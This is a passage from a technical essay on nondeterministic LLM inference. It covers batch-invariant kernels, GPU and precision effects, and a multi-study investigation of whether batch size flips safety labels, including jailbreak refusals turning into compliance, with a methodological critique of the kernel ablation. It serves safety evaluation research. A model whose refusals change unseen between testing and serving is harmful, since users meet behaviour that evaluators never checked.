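3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the replay and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the KV cache entries with those from the replay, because the originals may differ in their last digits even where the tokens match.

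In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary server's 931. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 recomputed between 0 and 11 per cent of tokens, depending on the workload.

LLM-42 saves time and also helps identify the cause. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of additions directly, whatever the batch size, whereas LLM-42's replay fixes the shape of the batch and leaves most of the standard kernels unchanged. If thread timing changed the order of additions, two replays of the same tokens could disagree and the scheme would fail. However, Gond and colleagues mainly evaluate speed, so this argument rests on how the kernels work rather than on a separate test.

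### Changing the GPU as well as the batch

The 12 set-ups that Yuan and colleagues compared were all the combinations of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They counted a problem as divergent if the 12 answers were not all identical. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the results were:

| Format | Problems that diverged | Average position of first difference | Standard deviation of accuracy |
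|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0.12 points |

Nearly every answer changed in BF16, but accuracy varied by only about one point, far less than on the 30 problems of AIME'24. In FP16, the first difference came much later, but accuracy was no steadier.

These results don't show whether thread timing plays a part, because they compare different set-ups rather than repeated runs of the same one. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger batches are more stable. On MATH500, the average standard deviation of the top token's probability was 0.38 percentage points at a batch size of 8 and 0.34 at 32. Each figure measures variation across GPU types and counts at one batch size, so the difference suggests that the choice of GPUs matters slightly less with large batches. It doesn't measure the effect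 of changing the batch size itself.

Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and computing time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. On AIME'24, the DeepSeek model scored 43.3 per cent with LayerCast in all six A100 set-ups, while its BF16 scores ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 per cent.

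LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't keep the order of additions constant. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through it on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, and none gave identical bits on all three. NVIDIA's library chooses different kernels for different GPUs, and tensor cores do arithmetic differently between generations.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32. It replaces LayerCast's matrix multiplications with kernels that avoid tensor cores and set the order of additions from the shape of the matrices alone. All seven tests then gave identical bits on the three GPUs. The researchers also compared whole answers from three models on four benchmarks:

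| System | Problems whose answers differed between GPU types |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31 to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0 to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0%, except for 0.08% in one of the 12 combinations |

The step from LayerCast to ReproFuse changed only the multiplication kernels in the software, so it is a mechanism ablation of those kernels. It removed nearly all the remaining differences and made the model 1.17 to 3.1 times faster. The 0.08 per cent is a single problem, which Cooper and colleagues traced to the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

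They also repeated each run on the same GPU with different random seeds. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so they attribute any difference to how the server formed its batches. In ordinary BF16, ten of the 12 combinations showed differences in 6 to 25 per cent of comparisons, and the other two showed none. ReproFuse and LayerCast both showed no differences. LayerCast's multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant, so identical text is weak evidence that the underlying numbers are identical.

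Cooper and colleagues can also explain why FP32 leaves a few flips behind. They measured the top-two margin at 2.6 million positions and found that, for small values, the share of margins below x is roughly proportional to x. If a change of GPU shifts the margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at one token is about

p = ½ · ρ · |Δ|

where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. The half is there because only a shift in one direction can reverse the choice. Take ρ = 0.1 and a 500-token answer. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063, which gives p = 0.00315 and a 79 per cent chance of at least one flip. Between the A100 and the L40S, LayerCast's median shift was 0.000018, which gives a chance of about 0.05 per cent. Making the rounding ten times finer makes flips about ten times rarer, but no level of precision short of exact agreement eliminates them. When Cooper and colleagues made a fuller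 version of this prediction for 18 combinations of model, benchmark and system, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5.

### What batch invariance leaves uncontrolled

Batch-invariant kernels give repeatable answers on one set-up, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or version of PyTorch may produce different numbers.

The number of GPUs can also affect the result. In *tensor parallelism*, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication, and the server then adds their partial results. Splitting the work among four GPUs instead of two changes how the additions are grouped, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order within and between GPUs, so the result is the same for any number of GPUs. This is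 especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the training software and the server often divide the model differently.

Some kernels are batch-invariant only for a certain range of batch sizes. ReproFuse produces the same output bits for a request at every batch size from 1 to 64, but the result changes at 65, where the software switches to a different configuration.

A batch invariance setting may also fail to make a model batch-invariant. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's batch invariance code and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a later problem. The test runs one prompt with speculative decoding, where the model processes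 four tokens per step, and again without it, where the model processes one. With batch invariance switched on, the outputs should match. The test passed on other hardware, but on L4 GPUs the outputs sometimes differed, even though the L4 meets the hardware requirement in vLLM's documentation.

No kernel can correct for a prompt that changes. The template for Llama-3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date into the prompt. When their runs continued past midnight, the date change alone made answers differ between GPUs on as many as 37.6 per cent of problems. Cooper and colleagues set the date to a fixed value before measuring anything else.

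## Batch size and refusals

Many changes that batching causes are harmless, such as "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York". Kadadekar asked whether batching can also change a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Safety testers usually treat a model's refusal of a prompt sent alone as evidence of how it will behave on a server, where the same prompt may share a batch with others. If batch size can turn a refusal into compliance, that assumption is wrong for some prompts.

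Kadadekar's kernel experiment on 55 cases was the last of four studies, A to D, which he combined in a workshop paper in May 2026. The unit in all four is a *row*, which is one prompt given to one model under two or more serving conditions. Software labelled each answer, and Kadadekar counted the label changes between conditions. All four studies used greedy decoding.

### Study A: finding the flips

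Study A covered 31,410 rows from three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). In the main part, Kadadekar ran each prompt at batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and compared each answer with the one at batch size 1. Some prompts tested safety. Others tested capabilities such as general knowledge and served as a control, because a disturbance that affects all answers equally should change safety and capability labels at the same rate. Safety labels changed in 0.51 per cent of rows and capability labels in 0.14 per cent.

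Many of those flips were scoring errors. The software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals written with a curly one. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), from the research project behind the paper, fixing this removed five of 49 safety flips, all five from one prompt. Of the 44 that remained, 26 were changes for the worse and 18 for the better.

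One person then read 63 candidate rows and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model refused both times but in different words. No second reader checked these judgements. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 per cent. Seventeen is 0.16 per cent of roughly 10,600, so the rate seems to cover only part of the 31,410 rows.

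Banterhearts also repeated the experiment on 187 prompts per model, chosen because they had flipped before or had scores near the middle of the scale. Flips were more common, as one would expect from that choice: 1.68 per cent of safety rows and 0.42 per cent of capability rows. Multiplying the published rate for each task by its number of rows gives these counts:

| Task | What it tests | Rows | Label flips |
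|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing plainly harmful instructions | 390 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | 435 | 5 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 390 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 390 | 12 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 600 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 600 | 0 |

The gap between the safety and capability flip rates depends heavily on whether TruthfulQA counts as a safety task. Banterhearts classifies it as one, but Kadadekar's appendix lists it under capability. Moving it to capability gives 15 flips in 1,215 safety rows (1.2 per cent) and 17 in 1,590 capability rows (1.1 per cent), so the fourfold difference almost disappears.

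Refusals rarely changed. Banterhearts describes 16 of the flips as moves from refusal to compliance. But only five flips came from tasks that test refusal, so the rest of the 16 must be misleadingly named changes in truthfulness or bias. The label did not change for any answer to a plainly harmful AdvBench instruction.

In the main part of Study A, the test program sent several requests at the same moment, which doesn't guarantee that the server computes them together as a batch. Kadadekar therefore repeated some rows by sending all the prompts as a list in a single request. Safety labels changed in 0.80 per cent of these rows, and the two methods agreed on 99.4 per cent.

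That agreement is weak evidence, because two methods that each flip under 1 per cent of rows will agree on nearly all of them anyway. The repeat experiment is more informative. On the 748 rows that Banterhearts ran both ways, the published percentages work out to nine flips with simultaneous requests and 15 with a list. Seven rows flipped under both, which would rarely happen if the two sources of error were unrelated.

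### Studies B and C: more models and mixed batches

Study B extended the test to 127,224 records and 15 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. Safety labels no longer flipped more often than capability labels. The ratio of safety flips to capability flips was 0.94, compared with 3.7 in Study A. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models, but the type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile.

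The rate at which batching changed a model's text at all was the best predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a safety label can't flip unless the text changes. The predictor is still useful, since comparing two texts takes much less work than judging whether each is safe.

Study C tested whether the other requests in a batch matter. It used *continuous batching*, where new requests join as earlier ones finish, with a batch size of eight and five mixtures of neighbouring prompts. Across 14,250 records, Kadadekar found no overall effect. A smaller comparison in Study A's repeat experiment had given a similar result. Surrounding a prompt with harmful, harmless or safety-related requests moved average safety scores by at most 1.9 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

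However, Study C is weak evidence that neighbours don't matter. It could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about nine times the safety flip rate in Study A. Kadadekar was also able to confirm shared batches from the server's scheduler in only 22.1 per cent of cases, and any runs in which requests didn't share a batch would dilute a real effect.

The direction of the flips also varied between studies:

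| Study | Flips towards less safe answers | Flips towards safer answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, after the apostrophe fix | 26 | 18 |
| B | 81 | 159 |
| C | 28 | 3 |

There is no reason to expect rounding errors to favour harmful answers, so a consistent tilt would need further explanation. These counts don't show a consistent tilt. Study B has more than three times as many flips as A and C together, and more of them go towards refusal than away from it. But its labels came from automated scoring that no human checked, and most of the candidate flips that the reviewer rejected in Study A came from the same kind of scoring.

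### Study D: 55 rows under two kernel modes

By this point Kadadekar had evidence that labels sometimes changed with batch size, but no evidence that the kernels caused the changes. According to Banterhearts, a reviewer had asked for an ablation. Kadadekar ran it on 24 May 2026, the day before the date on the preprint.

He took 55 rows from Study A whose labels had flipped: the 44 safety rows that remained after the apostrophe fix and 11 from MMLU. He included flips that the human reviewer had not confirmed, because he wanted to know whether the recorded changes depended on the kernels, regardless of whether they reflected real changes in behaviour.

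The flips in Study A came from a laptop with an RTX 4080 GPU. vLLM's batch-invariant mode wouldn't start on that GPU because it had too little shared memory, so Study D used an H100. It ran vLLM 0.19.1 in FP16 at temperature 0, with answers of up to 256 tokens and FlashAttention as the attention software in both modes (Banterhearts, *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum*, 2026).

Each row was run four times, once alone and once in a batch in each of the two kernel modes. A flip means the solo and batched answers from the same mode have different labels.

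| Task | Rows | Label flips, standard mode | Label flips, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| BBQ | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| MMLU | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 55 | 22 | 0 |

The answer text changed in 25 rows in standard mode and in none in batch-invariant mode. All three models had flips in standard mode: one of 10 rows for Llama-3.2-1B, eight of 19 for Llama-3.2-3B and 13 of 26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

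Only the jailbreak prompts test refusal, so their result, four flips against none, is the most relevant to the paper's title. The other 18 of the 22 flips are changes in how the software scored answers about stereotypes or common falsehoods, not changes in refusal. They are just as useful for testing the kernels.

More than half the rows didn't flip on the H100 even in standard mode, and 30 gave exactly the same text alone and in a batch. The change of GPU is a likely reason, because it alters the rounding. Of the 22 rows that did flip, 15 moved in the same direction as in Study A.

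The scores also reveal that the batch-invariant setting changed some answers to prompts sent alone:

| Score | Solo answers, standard mode | Solo answers, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 24 | 27 |

At least five rows must have received different scores in the two modes, even without batching. Switching to batch-invariant kernels can therefore change the answer to a single request. A company that tested refusals on standard kernels would have to test them again after switching.

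### Pairing, rebuilt batches, hashes and logs

Kadadekar ran each row in both modes, which kept the model, task, batch size and prompt the same. If the two modes had used different rows, one set might have contained more prompts with narrow margins. Of the 55 rows, 22 flipped in standard mode, none flipped in batch-invariant mode and 33 flipped in neither.

The test program used the task order to work out which prompts had originally been batched together. It then sent them as Study A had, using simultaneous requests for 46 rows and a single request containing a list of prompts for nine. In standard mode, 18 of the 46 and four of the nine flipped. The nine are safer evidence, because simultaneous requests may reach the server at slightly different times. Banterhearts acknowledges that the program rebuilds the groups without replaying the server's original schedule, so a rebuilt batch may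 differ from the original in ways that affect the kernels.

The program also computed a *hash* of each answer, a short code that almost always changes if any character changes. Comparing hashes guards against the kind of scoring errors that Study A found. If only the labels had stopped changing in batch-invariant mode, the scoring software might have failed to detect differences between the answers. But the texts were identical in all 55 rows, so undetected differences can't explain why the labels stopped changing.

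The hashes don't make the standard-mode labels more accurate. Nobody reviewed the 22 flips by hand. If real changes were as common among them as among the 63 rows in Study A, about six would be real, though rows that flip again on a second GPU may not be typical.

A *manipulation check* is evidence that the intended factor changed during the run. Here, the evidence was the server's start-up logs, which show vLLM registering replacement operations from its batch-invariance code. A validation script also confirmed that both modes had completed all 55 rows without errors. Without these checks, a mistyped setting that left both modes on the same kernels could have gone unnoticed, and missing answers could have been mistaken for answers that didn't flip.

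The logs are proof that the replacement code loaded, but not that every operation used it. monishver11 traced the failures on L4 GPUs to two operations that the setting didn't affect. The code for the lm_head never checked whether the setting was on. RMSNorm had a batch-invariant version, but PyTorch's compiler used a kernel it generated instead. A log line about registered replacements wouldn't reveal either gap. Comparing the logits of solo and batched runs bit by bit would be a stronger check. In Study D, any remaining gap did not change the text of these 55 answers.

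Neither Kadadekar nor Banterhearts reports a *solo-against-solo rerun*, in which the standard server answers each prompt twice, alone each time. Some of the 22 flips could therefore be run-to-run variation, which the batch-invariant kernels might also have removed. The solo reruns by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty make that unlikely, but those reruns used a different model and set-up.

Rerunning the fifty-five solo requests in standard mode would also have tested for an effect of the KV cache. With *prefix caching*, a server keeps the cache from one prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way. The server command that Banterhearts published doesn't turn this on or off. If it was on, the second request for a prompt could have reused entries from the first, so the solo and batched runs would have differed in more than batch size. The two modes may also have treated the cache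 differently, because vLLM's list of planned work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, includes prefix caching among the features that batch-invariant mode has still to support.

### What the batch-invariant setting changes

Setting one environment variable, VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, affects many parts of the server. The table below draws on vLLM's code for version 0.14 (an earlier release than the one in Study D), monishver11's notes on the 2026 code, and vLLM's documentation from about the time of the study.

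| Part of the server | What the setting does |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on A100, L4 and Blackwell GPUs | Replaces the standard kernels with ones that use fixed tile sizes and a fixed order of additions |
| Matrix multiplication on H100 GPUs | Keeps NVIDIA's library but cuts its working memory so far that it can't use split-K |
| Batched matrix multiplication (many separate products at once) | Replaces the kernel with one that adds in a fixed order |
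| RMSNorm, softmax, log-softmax and averages | Replaces the standard operations |
| FlashAttention | Stops it from splitting one token's sum between workers |
| Cascade attention, a shortcut for requests with a shared opening | Turns it off |
| Choice of attention software | Refuses to start with unsupported software, and warns that all but FlashAttention give only partial invariance |
| 16-bit multiplication | Forbids adding partial results at reduced precision |
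| FP32 multiplication | Turns off TF32, a faster format with fewer digits |
| NVIDIA's matrix library | Makes cuBLASLt the preferred version |
| Communication between GPUs | Fixes the method and number of channels, and turns off vLLM's own routine for adding results across GPUs |
| Compilation | Turns off ahead-of-time compilation |

Study D didn't divide a model among GPUs, so the communication settings couldn't have mattered, but most of the other settings could have. Kadadekar changed the matrix kernels, normalisation, attention and possibly the precision of intermediate sums all at once, so his result doesn't show which of these changes made the 22 flips disappear.

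It isn't clear which matrix kernels ran. According to a comment in the version 0.14 code, split-K is the only problem on the H100's generation of GPUs, so the code leaves NVIDIA's kernels in place. monishver11's notes contain the same instruction, but also quote code that switches a model's linear layers to the fixed-order kernel on any NVIDIA GPU. Linear layers account for most of a model's matrix multiplications. Depending on which code took effect in version 0.19.1, Study D either replaced NVIDIA's kernels in these layers or only stopped them from splitting sums.

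The same setting has different effects in different versions of vLLM. According to the current documentation, the server now keeps its own routine for adding results across GPUs but fixes the order of addition, and it runs some models without PyTorch's compiler. Anyone repeating Study D would need version 0.19.1, because with another version they would be testing a different set of changes.

vLLM also describes the feature as a beta. Around the time of the study, its list of tested models included Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B but not Llama-3.2-3B, which accounted for eight of the 22 flips. The developers have since added it. Study D gave no sign of trouble with that model: all 19 of its rows had identical text alone and in a batch once the setting was on.

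### What Kadadekar claims

Banterhearts lists four claims about Study D as established for these 55 rows: the standard server reproduces flips, the batch-invariant server removes them, the difference is too large to be chance, and the flips depend on the kernel path on this version of vLLM and this GPU. The run directly supports the first three. The fourth is reasonable if "kernel path" means everything in the table above, but the missing solo rerun leaves some doubt about whether batch size caused every flip.

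Study D also strengthens, but does not prove, two broader claims in the ledger. The first is that developers should test safety on the exact server set-up they intend to use. The second is that the content of neighbouring prompts doesn't cause the flips, since the flips disappeared when the kernels changed and the neighbours stayed the same. But this rules out only an influence that would survive the change of kernels. The content and length of neighbouring prompts could still affect how a standard kernel divides its work.

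Banterhearts lists six things that Study D does not establish:

- that batch-invariant kernels remove all refusal flips everywhere;
- that 40 per cent of ordinary prompts flip on a standard server;
- that all 22 flips were harmful changes in behaviour;
- that the result holds above temperature zero;
- that it holds for larger models or for models divided among several GPUs;
- what the batch-invariant setting costs in speed.

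Kadadekar chose the 55 rows because they had already flipped, so the rate of 22 out of 55, or 40 per cent, is how often known flips recurred. His closest figure to an overall rate is the 0.16 per cent from Study A, but he says even this isn't a proper population estimate because it depends on one reviewer. On speed, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a reinforcement learning run with bitwise-consistent kernels took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one, though training has different demands from answering users.

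A separate list of ten threats to validity repeats much of this. It doesn't include run-to-run variation, but it adds that the batches were reconstructions, that later versions of vLLM may behave differently, and that the full records contain generated answers that Banterhearts advises against releasing without approval. Kadadekar likewise recommends withholding the harmful prompts and completions. This is sensible for safety, but it makes it hard for outside researchers to rescore the 22 flips and find out how many were real.

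Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the server will use, and including capability prompts as a control. He doesn't argue against batching, and he would check quantisation first because its effects are much larger than those of batching. In Study A's repeat experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on refusal prompts fell from 0.80 with weights of about eight bits to 0.20 with weights of about two bits.

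Banterhearts lists rerunning the full prompt set in both modes as its top priority for future work. Study D could find flips only among 55 rows that had been unstable on a laptop GPU. It couldn't detect prompts that had been stable on the laptop but flip on an H100, or prompts for which the batch-invariant mode fails. A full run would include both kinds of prompt and give the overall flip rate for each mode.

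## What result would count against the explanation

Study D produced 22 label flips in standard mode and none in batch-invariant mode, as the kernel explanation predicts. This result is poor evidence for the explanation if it would have been the same even if the explanation were false.

### Tests that can fail

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry between proving and refuting an explanation. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen. A failed prediction likewise refutes the explanation that implied it, but a successful one doesn't prove the explanation, because another explanation may imply the same prediction. Popper concluded that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people would have expected a different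 result without the theory.

The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a routine in *Strong Inference* (1964). He recommended that researchers list rival explanations, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, run it carefully enough to get a clear result, and repeat the process with the explanations that remain. He also suggested asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove.

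Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, treats this as a matter of degree. Her *severity requirement* (*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, 2018) is that data support a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim.

vLLM's own tests are an example of low severity. On L4 GPUs, the regular batch invariance tests ran with PyTorch's compiler switched off. The RMSNorm fault that monishver11 traced arises only with the compiler on, so those tests could not have caught it. The test that did catch it on L4s passed 20 times in a row on A100s, although monishver11 believes the software had the same gaps there.

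### When a prediction fails

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the equipment and the conditions, and a failure shows only that something in the whole set is wrong. For a kernel swap, the set is roughly this:

- batch-dependent kernels cause the flips;
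- the new setting replaces every one of those kernels;
- the replacements really are batch-invariant on this GPU;
- the prompt, weights and decoding rule are the same in every run.

Together these imply that the flips will stop. If they continue, any of the four could be false.

The L4 failures followed this pattern. The outputs with and without speculative decoding diverged at token 81 in one failure and token 33 in another. The developers suspected a scheduling bug, a gap in batch invariance, or a timing change that had exposed an older fault. monishver11 noticed that the lm_head still used a standard kernel and replaced it, but the outputs diverged again, this time at token 32. Someone could have abandoned the kernel explanation after that result. monishver11 looked for another uncovered operation, found RMSNorm, and reports that the test passed consistently after the second fix.

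A researcher can protect a theory forever by blaming the set-up, since there is always another kernel to suspect. Blaming the set-up was reasonable here because each suspicion came with a prediction that the outputs would match once a particular operation was covered. That prediction failed for the lm_head and held for RMSNorm. A researcher can also limit the excuses in advance by checking whether the two runs' logits are bitwise identical. If they are and the tokens still differ, the kernels that computed the logits aren't responsible.

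Duhem had a second doubt, which applies directly to Platt's method. Excluding one of two explanations establishes the other only if there is no third, and physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possibility.

### The argument, premise by premise

Banterhearts argues for the kernel explanation in roughly these steps:

1. If batch-sensitive kernels cause the flips, batch-invariant kernels will remove them.
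2. If something else causes the flips, they will not disappear so cleanly.
3. All 22 flips disappeared.
4. Therefore batch-sensitive kernels cause the flips.

Premises 1 and 3 don't establish the conclusion because, as Popper argued, another cause could have led to the same result. The argument also needs premise 2, which is supposed to rule out rival explanations. Banterhearts names four, but not all of them predict that the flips will persist.

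| Rival explanation | What it predicts in batch-invariant mode | Does 0 of 55 exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt content | Nothing definite, because the prompt is the same alone and in a batch | It was never a complete rival, since it can't explain two answers to one prompt |
| Contamination from other requests | Flips persist if the leak is outside the replaced code | Only for leaks outside that code |
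| Scoring noise | Flips disappear | No |
| Randomness between runs | Flips persist if the randomness arises outside the replaced code | Only for randomness outside that code |

The scorer follows fixed rules, so it can register a false flip only when two texts differ. When the kernels make the texts identical, false flips disappear along with real ones. Study D therefore does not rule out the possibility that all 22 flips were scoring errors triggered by harmless rewording, although the kernels would still have caused the rewording.

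### Four outcomes that would have weakened it

Banterhearts also lists four results that would have weakened the kernel explanation.

| Outcome | What would have followed |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant mode produces about as many label flips as standard mode | The replaced kernels don't cause most of the flips, provided that the new ones really ran |
| Labels stop changing, but texts still change | Something outside the replaced kernels changes the text, and the drop in label flips may come from the scoring |
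| Batch-invariant mode won't start or fails validation | Nothing, because standard mode has no comparison |
| Standard mode produces no flips | Nothing, because there is no effect for the new kernels to remove |

Only the first two outcomes would have been evidence against the explanation. The others would have been failed experiments. One had already occurred when batch-invariant mode wouldn't start on the laptop, and Banterhearts sensibly treats that as a set-up problem. Another occurred in part, because standard mode produced no label flip to remove in 33 of the 55 rows, including all 11 from MMLU, so the label result rests on the other 22.

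The list doesn't cover intermediate results. If batch-invariant mode had left five of the 22 flips, Kadadekar could have decided that the setting had missed a kernel, that there was a second cause, or that five was close enough to zero. A threshold chosen beforehand would have settled how to treat that result. The four conditions appear in the same report as the results, and Banterhearts doesn't mention recording them before the run.

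### Success by construction

A sceptic could say that Study D was bound to succeed, so its prediction wasn't very risky. If the setting works as vLLM intends, a prompt gets the same label alone and in a batch, so there would be zero flips no matter what had been going wrong in the standard kernels. If some flips had remained, most engineers would have suspected that the setting was incomplete, as monishver11 did on the L4.

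But the setting controls only the operations it changes. If the server sometimes gave a batched request another user's cached keys and values, batch-invariant kernels would compute an exact, repeatable answer from the wrong numbers, and the flips would continue. They would also continue if batched prompts received a different template. Study D could have exposed faults like these but found none in 55 rows, which is good evidence that nothing outside the replaced path was producing these flips by itself.

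The test is much less able to rule out causes inside that path. Suppose, for illustration, that a bug in cascade attention let one request read part of another's text. The setting turns cascade attention off, so the flips would disappear even though rounding hadn't caused them, and Study D's result would still be 0 of 55.

The result also doesn't single out one of the several kernels that the setting changes. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. "Attention caused the flips" and "RMSNorm caused the flips" are in the same class if the only test is a switch that changes both.

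### The placebo problem

Another objection is that Kadadekar chose only rows that had flipped on a laptop, 55 in all. A flip needs a narrow margin and a disturbance that happens to push in the right direction, so many of these rows might stop flipping on any new execution path, batch-invariant or not. Similarly, patients who enrol in a medical trial when their symptoms are at their worst often improve without treatment, so trials use a placebo group to measure that improvement.

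In a mechanism ablation, a *placebo arm* is a run that changes something comparable but leaves the suspected cause in place. Study D had no planned one, but its standard mode served as one by accident, because moving from the laptop to the H100 changed the execution path while keeping ordinary batch-dependent kernels.

| | Laptop runs | Study D, standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | RTX 4080 Laptop, 12 GB | H100, 80 GB |
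| vLLM version | Whatever "latest" meant that day | 0.19.1 |
| PyTorch's compiler | Switched off | Not switched off in the published command |
| Number format | FP16 | FP16 |

The laptop details come from Banterhearts' account of a repeat experiment. The repeat began two days after the run that supplied the 55 rows, so the original set-up was probably the same.

After this change, 22 of the 55 rows still flipped, or 40 per cent. Suppose that any further change to another batch-dependent path would also keep each flip with a probability of 40 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of losing all 22 would then be

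0.6²² ≈ 0.000013, or about 1 in 76,000.

On these assumptions, the batch-invariant setting is very unlikely to have removed the flips merely by being different. The estimate is cautious in one way, because it ignores the other 33 rows, and a placebo path might have made some of those flip.

The 40 per cent figure comes from a change that involved a new GPU, a different use of the compiler and perhaps a new version of vLLM. That should disturb the arithmetic at least as much as swapping kernels on one machine. The 22 rows had also already flipped on two different paths, so they probably flip more readily than the average row in the set. Both facts suggest a survival rate above 40 per cent, which would make the loss of all 22 even less likely.

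It is less clear that the H100 flips were surviving laptop flips, since only 15 of the 22 went in their original direction, according to Kadadekar. If direction were a coin toss, 15 or more matches would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so some of these may be new flips on prompts with narrow margins. The estimate would still hold, because it needs only the rate at which such rows flip on a fresh path. Counting just the 15 as survivors lowers the rate to 27 per cent and raises the chance of losing all 22 to about 1 in 1,100.

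The weakest assumption is that the flips are independent. Study A ran each prompt at batch sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the same prompt could enter the set several times. If the 22 flips came from eight prompts, and each prompt kept or lost all its flips together, the chance would be 0.6⁸, or about 1 in 60. Banterhearts reports the number of rows but not the number of distinct prompts. The placebo explanation remains unlikely, but estimating how unlikely would require that number or a placebo arm.

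### Placebo kernels and unselected prompts

A planned placebo arm would use kernels that add in a different order from the standard ones but still let the order depend on the batch. An engineer could make them by changing the tile sizes and the point at which the kernel starts to split its sums. The placebo kernels should also change the answers to solo prompts about as often as the batch-invariant setting does, so that the two changes are similar in size. If the kernel explanation is right, flips should continue in the placebo arm, though perhaps on different rows. If the placebo also removed the flips, the fall from 22 to zero could result from how Kadadekar chose the rows.

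Interpretability researchers already use such controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a network whose internal state jumps between two clusters. The jumps stopped when the researchers suppressed either the "kick neurons" thought to trigger them or the neurons that fed noise to the kick neurons. The jumps continued when the researchers manipulated other neurons.

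Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, part of a web guide to grading claims about model internals, requires at least a random control. In its example, disabling 26 attention heads that supposedly perform a task lowers the model's score by 0.73, while disabling a random set of the same size lowers it by 0.12. The guide downgrades a claim if disabling the random set has an equal effect. Study D has no equivalent control.

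Researchers can also avoid the problem by using prompts that nobody selected for having flipped. At Study A's rate of 0.51 per cent, finding 22 label flips would take about 4,300 rows. Text changes are much more common. Batching changed the text of 5.7 to 9.5 per cent of answers in Study A, depending on the model and batch size, so a run of 1,000 unselected answers should show 57 to 95 text changes in standard mode, a similar number with placebo kernels and none in batch-invariant mode.

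### Restoring one kernel at a time

A *restoration test*, which puts standard kernels back one at a time into a fully batch-invariant server, could show which of them matter.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Flips return only with standard attention | Attention is enough to cause flips, and none of the other kernels is enough alone |
| Flips return with any of several kernels | There is more than one sufficient cause, so fixing a single kernel on a standard server won't stop all flips |
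| Flips return only when two kernels are restored together | The flips need the combined disturbance from both |

Each restored server follows a new execution path, so the original 22 rows may not be the ones that flip. Counting flips over many unselected prompts avoids this problem. Comparing solo and batched logits is even more sensitive, because it detects a disturbance even when no token changes.

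The L4 investigation was an unplanned restoration test. After monishver11 fixed the lm_head, RMSNorm was the only known batch-dependent operation left. The outputs still diverged, so RMSNorm was apparently enough to cause a flip. The notes don't describe the opposite test, with RMSNorm fixed and the old lm_head kernel restored, so they don't show whether the lm_head could cause one too. The lm_head did have some influence, because after it was fixed, the runs with and without speculative decoding swapped their choices of token following the same stretch of text.

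### Graded doses

More of a cause should often produce more of its effect. In the study of kick neurons, the scaling factor ran from 0, which silenced the relevant activity, to 2, which strengthened it, with several values in between. An engineer could similarly restore standard kernels in four layers of a model, then eight, then 16, and check whether the disturbance in the logits grows.

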